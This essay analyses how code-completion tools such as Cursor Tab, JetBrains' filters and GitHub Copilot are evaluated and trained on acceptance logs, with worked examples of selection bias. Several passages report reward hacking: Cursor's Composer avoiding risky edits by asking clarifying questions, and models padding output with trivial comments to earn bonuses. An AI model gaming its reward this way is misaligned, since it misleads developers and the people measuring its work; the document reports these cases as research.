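The team had set the trigger to block about 20% of the requests that reached it, but completions generated per user fell by only 13.8%. If both figures are right, users with the trigger had about 8% more opportunities for a completion (0.862 / 0.8 = 1.08). De Moor and colleagues conclude that blocking a completion changes what developers do next, which creates new opportunities.

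The numbers alone are weak evidence for this. If the 13.8% fall isn't significantly different from zero, its margin of error also includes 20%. But a short example shows why successive completions can't be independent.

Suppose a developer wants to write `total = sum(item.price for item in cart)`. They type `total = ` and pause. The tool suggests the remaining 32 characters and the developer accepts them. Later, the company replays this log to see what would have happened if a trigger had blocked the request. The replay removes the accept and all 32 characters. But if the request had actually been blocked, the developer might have typed `sum(`, paused again and accepted a completion for the remaining 28.

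| | Original log | Replay with the request blocked | What might have happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Characters typed | 8 | Unknown | 12 |
| Characters completed | 32 | 0 | 28 |
| Accepts | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Completions generated | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The replay overstates both the harm and the saving. With the trigger, the developer would have needed four more keystrokes, and the language model would have done just as much work.

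A replay can also err in the other direction. Suppose the tool next suggested `return total` and the developer accepted that too. Without the first completion, they might have written `return sum(item.price for item in cart)` by hand and never created the variable `total`. The second completion would then never have appeared, but the replay still counts it as an accept.

De Moor and colleagues count only completed characters in their offline tests, instead of estimating the share of completed code. That share depends on the total amount of code, which is unknown because the log doesn't contain what the developer would have typed after a different suggestion.

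The JetBrains experiments compare groups of users who have a model switched on or off throughout, so the results include the later effects of each hidden completion on the same user, such as a second request four characters further on. Randomly hiding individual completions in a live product wouldn't fully solve the problem, because hiding one can affect whether the developer accepts the next.

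## Training on accepts: short suggestions and Cursor's Tab model

JetBrains' trigger and filter control whether a completion appears, but they don't change the model that generates it. Toolmakers can also train that model on accepts and rejects. To do this, they need a reward, a number for how good each suggestion was, and an acceptance log seems to provide one without extra work.

### From an accept to a reward

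In a 2023 paper, Mozannar and colleagues reason that an accept can be read as a preference for the suggestion over no suggestion, and a reject as the opposite. On this reading, a model that learns to predict accepts is a reward model for programmers' preferences. The tool can use it to choose among several candidates, showing the one with the highest predicted chance of an accept, a method known as best-of-n. Alternatively, the tool's maker can train the code-writing model to produce suggestions that score highly.

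Each accept or reject in the log is a response to a single suggestion, but the tool uses the reward model's scores to compare suggestions with each other. In an ordinary log, short and long suggestions come from different moments. A closing bracket may get more accepts than ten lines of a new function just because it appeared at an easier moment. Unless the reward model accounts for how hard each moment was, it will give suggestions higher scores for being short.

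### Scoring fragments of correct code

Mozannar and colleagues suspected that ranking suggestions by predicted acceptance would favour short ones, and tested this on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. Each problem has a docstring (a description of what the function should do) and a correct solution, and the median solution is seven lines long. They trained a model on the Copilot telemetry to predict accepts from only the prompt and the suggestion. It predicted real accepts moderately well, with an AUC of 0.70.

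They then gave the model every opening fragment of each solution. For `return np.mean(x)`, the candidates range from `return` to the whole line. The shorter fragments are correct but incomplete, so a useful reward model should usually prefer the full solution.

When the prompt contained the docstring and one to three lines of the solution, the highest-scoring fragment fell in the first fifth of the available length for over 60 of the 164 problems, compared with about 33 if fragments were picked at random. For at least 40 problems, the highest-scoring fragment was a single token, a small unit of text such as a word or a bracket.

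When the prompt contained only the docstring, the winning fragments were spread almost evenly from the shortest to the longest (p = 0.53 in a test against an even spread), so the model favoured neither short code nor complete solutions.

Mozannar and colleagues caution that their model learned only from suggestions Copilot had shown, so some of the bias may come from Copilot if it mostly showed short ones. They add that the model's inputs were embeddings, or numerical summaries of the text, which might be biased in ways that a fine-tuned language model would not be.

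Copilot presumably seldom offered a bare `return`, so the model had few examples of how developers reacted to such fragments. Another acceptance model by the same researchers rated some single characters, such as a colon, as very likely to be rejected. The 40 single-token winners may therefore be bad guesses about unfamiliar suggestions. They don't show that developers would accept single tokens more often than full solutions.

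### Why shorter suggestions get more accepts

The bias is also to be expected because longer suggestions have more chances to contain a mistake. Suppose each line of a suggestion has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, and developers accept only suggestions that are entirely right. They would accept a one-line suggestion 90% of the time and a five-line suggestion 59% of the time, since 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. A tool that offered the same five lines one at a time would therefore have a 90% acceptance rate instead of 59%.

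Suggesting one line at a time can still make sense, because when one of the five lines is wrong, the developer loses only that line instead of the whole suggestion. The table uses the invented times from the earlier 20-second example: 4 seconds to write a line, 0.6 seconds to check it and 1 second to wait for each suggestion. It assumes that each line has ten tokens and that developers write whatever they reject by hand.

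| Size of each suggestion | Acceptance rate | Suggestions needed for five lines | Time saved over five lines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One token | 99% | 50 | −33 seconds |
| One line | 90% | 5 | 10 seconds |
| Five lines | 59% | 1 | 8 seconds |

Suggesting one line at a time saves slightly more time than suggesting five lines together. If each wait took 2 seconds, suggesting five lines would be better, saving about 7 seconds compared with 5 for one line at a time. The best length depends on such delays, but acceptance rate doesn't account for them and keeps rising as suggestions get shorter, even when they start to waste the developer's time.

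According to *The road to better completions*, GitHub optimised the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour "a high volume of simple and short suggestions". It began to optimise for accepted and retained characters as well. An early version of its later reinforcement learning produced completions that were too long and had too many comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary commentary.

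### Cursor's reward for staying silent

Cursor trains its Tab model directly on accepts. The model runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor, and it handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes how the company trains it with online reinforcement learning. The model makes suggestions to real users, Cursor assigns each outcome a reward, and training makes suggestions with high rewards more likely.

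Their example gives 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of an accept is $p$, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

Showing the suggestion therefore has a higher expected reward than staying silent only when the chance of an accept is above 25%. Rewards of $1-t$ for an accept and $-t$ for a reject would set the threshold at $t$ instead.

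Jackson and colleagues wanted the Tab model to use what it had already learned about code to avoid producing bad suggestions. This approach serves the same purpose as conditional suggestion display, Mozannar and colleagues' method for hiding unpromising suggestions, but without a separate filter.

The total reward over a log is the number of accepts minus a quarter of the number of suggestions shown. Of the two invented tools from the start, Tool A showed 200 suggestions and got 80 accepts, so it scores 80 − 50 = 30. Tool B showed 500 and got 150, so it scores 150 − 125 = 25. With a threshold of 20% instead of 25%, A would score 40 and B would score 50. Which tool ranks higher therefore depends on the threshold, and the ranking flips at about 23%.

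The example reward would still favour short suggestions. With the acceptance rates in the table above, a five-line suggestion earns 0.34 on average, a single line 0.65 and a single token 0.74. Jackson and colleagues say their real reward is more complicated because it accounts for a suggestion's size and the possibility of jumping elsewhere in the code to show more suggestions, but they don't publish the formula. Multiplying the example reward by the number of lines would raise the five-line suggestion's average to 1.70 and leave the single line's at 0.65.

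Rewards of this kind can have loopholes. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar method for Composer, Cursor's agent for whole coding tasks. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. The team noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward. In the Tab example, the reward for silence is also zero, but a model that stays silent too often misses the positive expected reward from suggestions with more than a 25% chance of being accepted.

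### Why the data has to be fresh

Cursor updates Tab with a policy gradient. The "policy" is the model, viewed as a set of probabilities $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for each possible action $a$ (a particular suggestion, or none) when the code is in state $s$. If $R$ is the reward, the average reward $J$ changes with the model's parameters $\theta$ according to

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

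Each accepted suggestion makes the model more likely to repeat that suggestion in similar code, and each rejected one makes it less likely to. Making no suggestion has a reward of zero and doesn't directly change the model. It becomes more likely when rejections make the alternatives less likely.

The formula averages over suggestions from the current model. Suppose that in some situation the old model offered a one-line suggestion 90% of the time and a longer one 10% of the time, and after an update each has a 50% chance. The old log contains nine times as many one-line suggestions as longer ones, so it no longer represents what the model does. One could correct for this by weighting each reaction to the longer suggestion by 5 and each reaction to the one-line suggestion by 0.56. But weighting can't help with suggestions the old model would never have made, because nobody has reacted to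 them yet.

Cursor therefore releases each new version to users and collects their reactions before the next update. This process takes 1.5 to 2 hours. At 400 million requests a day, about 25 to 33 million arrive in that time, although many don't lead to a suggestion. Jackson and colleagues write that training Composer on data from older versions would raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

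Fresh data would correct some of the errors in the HumanEval experiment. If Tab began suggesting bare `return`s because it wrongly predicted that users would accept them, users would reject them, and the next update would make these suggestions less likely. But if users did accept them, fresh data would reinforce the suggestions whether or not they saved time.

### Selection effects that remain

Fresh data doesn't show how users would have reacted to a suggestion when the model made none. Policy gradient methods rely on some randomness, so the model may occasionally make a suggestion where it usually makes none. With so many requests, even a 0.1% chance could produce thousands of reactions. But if the chance falls to nearly zero, the model stops learning about those situations, as it would with a strict filter.

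Unread suggestions are still in the data, and they can train the model to make fewer suggestions. Suppose developers read half of the suggestions, accept 40% of those, and never accept one without reading it. The overall acceptance rate is then 20%, which is below Cursor's example threshold, so training favors making no suggestion.

Inattention can also change which suggestions get the higher reward. If developers read 80% of short suggestions and accept half of those, the acceptance rate is 40%. If they read 50% of longer suggestions and accept 70% of those, the rate is 35%. The reward then favours short suggestions, even though developers who read a suggestion are more likely to accept it if it is longer.

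The definition of a reject matters too. Jackson and colleagues don't give their definition, but RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, which documents a similar training system, does. That system records a reject if the user makes any other edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. A developer who types out the suggested line by hand would therefore teach the model not to suggest it.

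Users also disagree about how often they want suggestions. Cognition, which makes the Windsurf editor, reports in *Windsurf Tab v2* that some users called a model "too aggressive" while others found the same model "not bold enough". It added a setting that lets users choose. A model trained with one threshold on everyone's accepts would instead learn a compromise weighted toward the people who use the tool most.

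### Fewer suggestions and more accepts

Cursor's new Tab model makes 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate is 28% higher. If both figures are relative changes for the same amount of coding, developers accepted only about 1% more suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) but saw fewer that they didn't want.

This is still a good result. Hiding 21% of the old model's suggestions without losing any accepts would have raised the acceptance rate by 27%. Tab did slightly better than that perfect filter, so the suggestions themselves probably also changed, and may have become more accurate or merely shorter. The post doesn't give their length or explain how the company compared the two models.

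GitHub has had similar results with its next edit suggestions, and its reinforcement learning for them used a language model's grades instead of accepts. *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions* (2025) compares three releases with the versions they replaced.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Implied number of accepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cursor Tab, September 2025 | −21% | +28% | +1% |
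| GitHub next edits, April 2025 | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| GitHub next edits, May 2025 | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| GitHub next edits, November 2025 | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. GitHub's May release has almost the same pattern as Cursor's, so a toolmaker can evidently get this pattern without training on accepts. The April release is the only one that clearly increased the number of accepts, and it has the smallest rise in acceptance rate.

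Cognition didn't want a "Captain Obvious" model that makes a suggestion only once an hour, so it held the frequency of suggestions constant and tried to maximize the total amount of code accepted. It reports 54% more characters per suggestion at the same acceptance rate, which would mean roughly 54% more accepted code if accepted suggestions lengthened as much as rejected ones.

### Learning from the code developers write

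Toolmakers can avoid using accepts by comparing a suggestion with reference code, usually what the developer went on to write. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is common for completion because suggestions are often fragments that can't run, which rules out the usual alternative of rewarding code for passing tests.

*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version at the Chinese technology company Tencent. When its tool CodeBuddy requests a completion, the system records the code just before and after the cursor. Once the developer moves to another file or changes that surrounding code, the system saves the code now between those two parts. A language model trims this to the piece the developer needed at the time of the request, and a second check removes faulty or ambiguous examples. The completion model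 then learns to produce the trimmed code in the remaining examples.

With this method, a developer who ignores a good suggestion and types the same line adds an example in the suggestion's favour. The method also covers moments when the tool sent a request but showed nothing.

Another Tencent team found that such cases are common. In *From Guessing to Placeholding*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 3 million interactions. In 61% of them, the developer either accepted the suggestion and then edited it, or rejected it and wrote code more than 80% similar to it. The paper doesn't give separate figures for the two groups.

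Reference code has its own selection effect, because what developers write depends on what they were shown. CodeBuddy's users take more than a third of their code from the tool, so unless Dong and colleagues remove that code, an earlier version of the model wrote much of the reference code and developers left it in place, perhaps without much thought. Dong and colleagues also acknowledge that the final code can be a quick hack. A good suggestion can also look different from the reference, for example by using a loop where the developer wrote `sum(prices)`.

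Someone also still has to decide how long suggestions should be. Dong and colleagues train on fewer very short completions, such as closing brackets, and on more of medium length. *Enhancing Repository-Level Code Completion with Reinforcement Learning in Real-World Scenarios* (Dai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward for similarity to the reference and for correct identifiers, such as function and variable names, with a bonus for completions of exactly one line. The method raised the share of exact matches on a Python benchmark from 20% to 36%, compared with 32% for ordinary fine-tuning. The bonus suits this benchmark, which scores only the next line, but Dai and colleagues did not test the model with users.

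Other systems reward a match with the developer's next change. *NES* (2025) gives full credit for reproducing that edit, partial credit for something similar and −1 for anything else. JetBrains instead trained *Mellum* on completions that a language model had labeled good or bad. This brought the average length of its completions, in lines, closer to that of the real code, and exact matches on the company's own benchmark rose from 30% to 43%.

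Companies that have switched from training on accepts to training on reference code still judge the result by accepts. Over five months, CodeBuddy's acceptance rate inside Tencent rose from 25.7% to 35.7%, while the share of code written by the tool rose only from 35.2% to 38.3%. If the number and length of suggestions and the total amount of code had stayed the same, that share should have reached about 49%, so the tool was probably showing fewer or shorter suggestions. Changes in users or their work over those months could also account for some of the rise in acceptance rate.

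### Do developers get more done?

No published study seems to have tested whether training a completion model on accepts makes developers faster or their code better. In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues called for a user study of their filter and warned that acceptance rate could stop being a good measure once it became a target. Cursor's post on Tab reports only how many suggestions the model made and how often users accepted them.

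In an A/B experiment on Composer, Cursor's agent, the new version's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. But the new version was also 10.3% faster, and the speed alone could have pleased users. Composer's reward also comes from users' responses to an agent, so the result is weak evidence about training a completion model on Tab presses.

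The best evidence on developers' time comes from a method that bases its reward on how much editing the developer would have to do, rather than on accepts. Zhu and colleagues trained models to leave a blank where the right code is uncertain, such as the upper limit of a loop, so that the developer can jump to it and fill it in. If filling a blank takes 1 second and correcting a wrong guess takes 4, a blank saves time on average whenever the best guess has less than a 75% chance of being right.

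In an A/B experiment with 1.8 million interactions, developers spent an average of 2.3 seconds reading and editing each completion with blanks, compared with 3.3 seconds for each one without. The completions with blanks were slightly longer, so the shorter time didn't come from offering less code. The experiment measured time per completion rather than time per task, and it tested the blanks and the training together.

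Offline tests suggest that the choice of reward contributed little. For one model, ordinary training on developers' edited code cut the estimated amount of editing from 61% to 39% of the text. Adding examples with blanks reduced it to 38%, and reinforcement learning reduced it to 36% with the special reward and 37% with a reward based on plain similarity.

Cursor could run the missing test by randomly keeping some users on a Tab model that wasn't trained on accepts. It could then compare how much code survives, how long similar tasks take, and how often people press Tab.

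## GitHub Copilot in 2026: measuring suggestions by several outcomes

Microsoft tests candidate models for Copilot in randomised experiments on live users, though it doesn't reward the newest model for accepted suggestions. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, a technical report from November 2026, covers 24 candidates and gives margins of error for 12 live measures.

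### One model in place of three

Copilot used to have separate models for completions, edits near the cursor and long-distance edits. The editor queried them in a fixed order, and a single suggestion could take up to four model calls. In the team's example, a developer working on a program about feeding penguins types `class Fa`. The completion model always went first and could only add to the existing text, so it suggested `FastingPenguin`. The unified model now replaces `Fa` with `Fish`.

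The new model can return several edits in one response. The editor shows the first and stores the rest, so a developer who accepts one edit can get the next without another request. Microsoft merged the two kinds of next edit suggestion in phase 1 and added completions in phase 2. Paid Copilot users can now use the resulting model in VS Code, according to VS Code's *Technical report on the unified GitHub Copilot inline suggestions model* (2026).

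Next edit suggestions are no longer limited to moments when the completion model produced no suggestion. But the unified model now selects the type of suggestion to fit each situation, so comparing acceptance between types still means comparing different situations.

### Averages per user

For each experiment, Microsoft picks a small random fraction of VS Code users and splits them at random between the versions. Most experiments ran for at least a week. The main measures are averages per user:

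- suggestions shown, accepted, dismissed and ignored
- accepted characters that the user hasn't reverted after 30 seconds and after 5 minutes
- the share of users who accept suggestions on at least two different days
- the delay before a suggestion appears

Acceptance rate isn't one of the listed outcomes. A change to the tool can affect both the number of suggestions accepted and the number shown. An average per user divides by the number of people assigned to each version, which the tool can't affect, so a filter can't improve the average just by shrinking the denominator. Someone who gets annoyed and turns suggestions off also lowers the average, provided the team keeps them in it.

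Three of Microsoft's experiments show the difference. In each, both groups had the same model, and only the editor's handling of it varied.

| Change to the editor | Shown per user | Accepted per user | Implied acceptance rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suggestions take 11% longer to appear | −8.4% | −7.9% | +0.6% |
| Suggestions appear only once complete | −6.5% | −10.2% | −4.0% |
| Ignored suggestions don't reappear | −5.3%* | −1.5%* | +4.0% |

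The last column is calculated from the other two, and an asterisk marks changes that were not statistically significant. In the first experiment, one group's editor used an older method of speeding up the model, and many of its suggestions presumably came too late to appear. The delay clearly reduced accepts, but the loss would not have shown up in the acceptance rate. In the third experiment, the code would have seemed better if judged by acceptance rate, although it was the same and accepts didn't increase.

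Averaging per user also helps reduce the effect of developers' habits of accepting suggestions. Microsoft's margins of error reflect differences between people, so a few frequent accepters are less likely to produce the kind of false lead that looked certain in the earlier example of 50 developers.

The number of accepted suggestions per user still favours short suggestions. Counting the characters that users retain corrects for this and, like the strong acceptance measure at Ansible Lightspeed, excludes code that developers soon remove. But this count can rise just because suggestions get longer. A few very active users could also dominate the total, so Microsoft counts at most 35,000 characters per user.

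The measures can also miss faults that are obvious to someone using the tool. In the second round of phase 1, two candidates met all the numerical criteria, but further testing found misplaced insertions, duplicated code and too many suggestions. A developer may accept a line in the wrong place and then move it. The log still records an accept, and may count all the line's characters as retained.

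### An offline test built from old reactions

Live experiments take days, so Microsoft screens candidate models offline first. Its main offline test, Pseudo-Online Evaluation, uses equal numbers of recorded moments in which developers accepted an earlier model's suggestion, rejected one, or were offered none. The candidate responds to the same code, and a language model judges each edit the candidate proposes. Microsoft gives the judge the earlier suggestion and its outcome, and uses the verdicts to estimate the candidate's acceptance and rejection rates.

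In Copilot Arena, judges that saw only code often disagreed with developers, so showing a judge the developer's reaction to an old suggestion should help, at least when the new suggestion is similar. If the old model suggested `FastingPenguin` and the developer rejected it, the judge has good reason to mark down another name about fasting, but the rejection is much weaker evidence about `Fish`.

The test inherits the selection effects in the original log. It covers only moments when the old editor made a request, and only people who had left suggestions on. Its equal groups also don't match the mixture in real use, so the estimated rates can help compare candidates but not predict how often developers will accept suggestions.

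Unread suggestions cause a subtler problem for one of the team's key scores, which divides how often a candidate model offers no suggestion in the rejected group by how often it offers none in the accepted group. The final phase 1 model scored 2.23, so it withheld suggestions more than twice as often where developers had rejected the old suggestion as where they had accepted it.

Suppose a model makes no suggestion in 20% of cases where the old suggestion was good and 70% of cases where it was bad. With perfect labels, its score would be 3.5 (70/20). But if half of the rejected suggestions were good ones that nobody read, the model would make no suggestion in only 45% of the rejected cases, and its score would fall to 2.25 (45/20). A modest score can therefore result from a poor model or from inaccurate labels.

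### Rewarding a judge's verdict

The training reward, either 1 or 0 for each response, also depends on a judge. Fixed rules give a 0 for serious faults, such as repeating nearby lines or breaking code that previously compiled. Otherwise, a language model rates the edit from 0 to 1, and only a rating of at least 0.8 earns a reward of 1. If the reference answer is an edit and the model offers none, a separate judge decides whether making no edit was reasonable. If the reference answer is no edit, any edit gets a 0.

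Accepts still influence training indirectly. An AI agent compared the judge's verdicts with developers' reactions recorded in the offline test, studied samples of the judge's mistakes and revised its instructions. After 24 rounds, the judge wrongly failed 8.4% fewer suggestions and wrongly passed 1.1% fewer. A verdict counts as wrong when it disagrees with the developer's reaction, so if a developer dismissed a good suggestion because it came at a bad time, the judge is marked wrong for passing it.

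This probably does less harm than training directly on dismissals, because general instructions can't encode every odd case in a log. But as Microsoft acknowledges, it makes the offline scores less independent, because the team tuned the judge on the same examples it later used to evaluate the models.

Models can also exploit rewards that don't use accepts. An early version of the reward included a bonus for responses with several edits, and Microsoft removed it after models learned to collect it by adding trivial comments. In phase 2, Microsoft was concerned that suggestions were too short, so it added a second judge that fails incomplete completions, such as one with only a function's opening line when the reference also includes the body. This change and some longer training examples together raised the average insertion from 38 to 59 characters.

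### How well offline scores predicted live results

Microsoft compared offline scores with live results for the 20 candidates whose experiments ran to completion. The table shows some of the rank correlations, each based on 8 to 10 candidates.

| Offline score | Live measure | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estimated acceptances per rejection | Dismissals | −0.71 | −0.45 |
| Estimated acceptances per rejection | Characters kept after 5 minutes | 0.10 | −0.24 |
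| Simulation Tests | Accepts | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Simulation Tests | Dismissals | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Multi-line completion test | Characters kept after 5 minutes | 0.22 | 0.36 |

None of the correlations is statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The first row is the most encouraging, since candidates that scored better on the test built from old reactions had fewer dismissals in both phases. But the 95% intervals for that correlation are wide, from −0.95 to −0.09 in phase 1 and from −0.92 to 0.34 in phase 2. Scores on the same test had no consistent relationship with how much code developers kept.

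Simulation Tests replay recorded editing sessions and compare the candidate's suggestions with examples that people have labelled good or bad. Candidates with higher scores also had more dismissals, probably because they made more suggestions of every kind rather than because the test failed. Their higher numbers of shown suggestions support this explanation.

Selection probably weakens these correlations. In the later rounds, candidates reached a live experiment only after doing well offline. Microsoft also left out four candidates whose experiments it had stopped early, mostly because of clear losses. The remaining candidates were therefore more alike than the full set, and chance could affect their order more. The offline tests may be better at rejecting bad models than at ranking good ones, but these data can't establish that.

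### Results of the two phases

The table gives the live results for the models Microsoft released. Phase 1 compares the merged next edit model, used alongside the old completion model, with the original three models. Phase 2 compares the fully unified model with the phase 1 system, first with the new model alone and then with four added changes to the editor. An asterisk marks results with a p-value below 0.05, uncorrected for multiple tests.

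| Change per user | Phase 1 | Phase 2, model only | Phase 2, model and editor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shown | +2.3% ± 8.6 | +7.7% ± 6.9* | +4.8% ± 6.2 |
| Accepted | −2.6% ± 9.4 | +2.9% ± 7.5 | +4.4% ± 7.4 |
| Dismissed | +16.0% ± 19.1 | +12.2% ± 12.2* | −10.1% ± 9.9* |
| Ignored | +3.4% ± 8.5 | +9.3% ± 6.9* | +5.6% ± 6.1 |
| Characters kept after 5 minutes | +1.3% ± 9.6 | −11.6% ± 7.8* | −2.4% ± 6.0 |
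| Time to display | −6.8% ± 2.0* | −10.8% ± 1.6* | −11.0% ± 1.1* |

Phase 1 cut the time to display by 6.77% with no significant loss on the quality measures, though there may still have been a loss. The interval for dismissals runs from a 3% fall to a 35% rise, and Microsoft warns that a non-significant result doesn't show that two versions are equivalent.

At the start of phase 2, Microsoft replaced the completion model with the phase 1 model, without further training. Accepts fell by 22% and characters kept after 30 seconds by 19%. Training on completions then raised accepts slightly above their original level, but retained characters were still down by about 12%, so developers kept roughly 14% fewer characters per accept. The loss was no larger after 5 minutes than after 30 seconds, which suggests that the accepted suggestions were shorter or that developers removed the extra code almost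 immediately.

With the editor changes, that loss was no longer significant, and dismissals fell by 10.06% (p = 0.045). Microsoft reports 12 measures per experiment, so a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, requires a p-value below about 0.004. The reductions in delay easily meet that threshold, but the fall in dismissals doesn't. The correction also doesn't account for the other candidate models. Microsoft used the same experiments to choose the released models and to report their results, so the estimates probably overstate those models' improvements.

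A fall in dismissals would also affect few of the suggestions developers see. In the phase 1 system, developers dismissed 2.4% of ghost text and 6.9% of suggestions shown in other ways, such as side by side with the existing code. Ignored suggestions must be far more common, and their estimated number rose. If the estimates are right, developers saw more suggestions they didn't use but explicitly dismissed fewer of them.

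The two phases also don't show whether the final system gets fewer dismissals than the original. Phase 1 may have added more dismissals than phase 2 removed, and Microsoft never compared the two systems directly.

The second part of VS Code's *Building the new GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions Model* (September 2026) describes "measurable improvements in user satisfaction". The technical report's evidence is weaker. Microsoft surveyed about 200 of the most active users in an internal test of the new model, and 25 replied. Three thought suggestions had improved and 22 noticed no difference. Very active users are unlikely to include people who had given up on suggestions, and the respondents knew they were in an experiment.

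Sixteen of them also described problems or improvements they wanted. Six mentioned trouble with the editor, including suggestions that intercepted Tab or Enter, appeared during typing or were hard to dismiss. Intercepting Tab can also add accidental accepts to the log.

### Dismissing the same suggestion twice

The new model alone produced 12% more dismissals than the phase 1 system, but with the editor changes it produced 10% fewer. Most of that reversal seems to come from one of those changes.

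The old completion system removed ghost text when the developer moved the cursor. Next edit suggestions stayed because they can arrive while the cursor is moving, and the unified system applied this behaviour to all suggestions. A developer could therefore ignore ghost text, move the cursor and see the same suggestion again as a next edit, perhaps in a side-by-side display. Microsoft changed the editor so that ignored suggestions no longer came back in another form.

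It tested this change with the same model in both groups. Dismissals per user fell by 22.40% (± 8.87) and ignored suggestions by 5.77%, with no significant change in accepts or retained characters. The group with the change also appears in the last column of the phase 2 results, so we can combine the two comparisons. Without the change, the new system would have had about 16% more dismissals than the phase 1 system (0.899 / 0.776 = 1.16). Much of the apparent improvement therefore depends on fixing a problem that the merger had probably helped create.

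More than a fifth of the dismissals in the group without the fix thus depended on how the editor handled suggestions that developers had already ignored. The first display was recorded as "ignored" and the second as "dismissed", though the developer's opinion of the code may not have changed. The dismissal could mean that the suggestion was bad, that it was in the way, or that the developer was tired of seeing it.

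Developers seem to have dismissed repeated suggestions about five times as often as other suggestions. This is a rough estimate. It assumes that the 5.3% fall in suggestions shown came entirely from showing fewer repeats, and the actual fall could be anywhere from zero to about 11%.

Speed may also have contributed and, like the previous explanation, it doesn't involve the quality of the code. The editor had stored the repeated suggestions and could show them almost at once, which can interrupt someone who is typing. Microsoft tested speed separately by removing a 200-millisecond delay before stored suggestions appear, but the change in dismissals (+14% ± 26) was too uncertain to show whether speed had an effect.

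If the first display of a suggestion already counted as a rejection, a repeat gives a model trained on dismissals a second negative example for the same code, and the model learns to avoid whatever the editor tends to show again. A toolmaker can reduce this effect by giving each suggestion an ID that stays the same when it reappears, then treating all its displays as one case. The log should also record the form of each display. In the phase 1 system, developers dismissed suggestions shown outside ghost text almost three times as often as ghost-text suggestions, though the two groups also contained different kinds of edits.

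### Letting developers choose how much they see

A per-user average hides differences in how many suggestions people want. *Tune GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions with Configurable Eagerness* (Steenhoek and Abdullaev, 2026) describes a three-level setting that Microsoft introduced in October. Low eagerness gives fewer and smaller suggestions, medium keeps the default behaviour, and high gives more and larger ones. In a demonstration starting from the first line of a Python class, the low setting produces five small suggestions and the high setting three larger ones.

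One model provides all three levels, and a short tag in its prompt selects the level. To train it, the team collected responses from several versions of the model, kept the good ones and sorted them by how many characters they changed. The levels are therefore based on the amount of editing rather than on how often developers accepted the suggestions.

The setting shows a developer's preference more clearly than a dismissal does, because the developer has chosen directly how much help they want. But it makes acceptance rates harder to compare, because different kinds of developers choose each level. Suppose some developers are keen on suggestions and others are wary, and the high setting lowers the acceptance rate by 5 percentage points for both groups. Suppose also that everyone on the same setting sees the same number of suggestions.

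| | Low eagerness | High eagerness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of users who are keen | 20% | 80% |
| Keen users' acceptance rate | 40% | 35% |
| Wary users' acceptance rate | 20% | 15% |
| Overall acceptance rate | 24% | 31% |

The high setting appears 7 points better, although switching any developer to it would worsen their rate. A company that made it the default on this evidence would be generalizing from its keenest users to everyone else.

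Counts per user don't solve this problem, because the developers chose their own groups. Counts also don't reflect the size of each suggestion. A developer who accepted every suggestion in the demonstration would record five accepts on low and three on high, but would get more code on high.

Comparing the same people before and after they switch avoids some of these problems but adds another. Developers may turn eagerness down after an unusually bad day, when the next day would probably have been better anyway, so the low setting would look more helpful than it is. The medium group is also hard to interpret because it mixes people who like the default with people who have never opened the menu.

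Microsoft can still test a new model fairly by assigning it at random among users who have already chosen an eagerness level. It should group them by their level before the experiment, because a model that makes too many suggestions may lead some users to switch to low eagerness. If the analysis used their current level, the medium group would no longer include the users who switched from medium to low because the model annoyed them, and the model's results in that group would look better than they should.

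Testing the levels themselves requires a different experiment. Microsoft could give new users a random starting level, let them change it, and compare everyone by the level they started with. Because some users would switch, the comparison would understate the difference between the levels. But the groups would start out alike, and the share of users who left each level would show which default they found least suitable.
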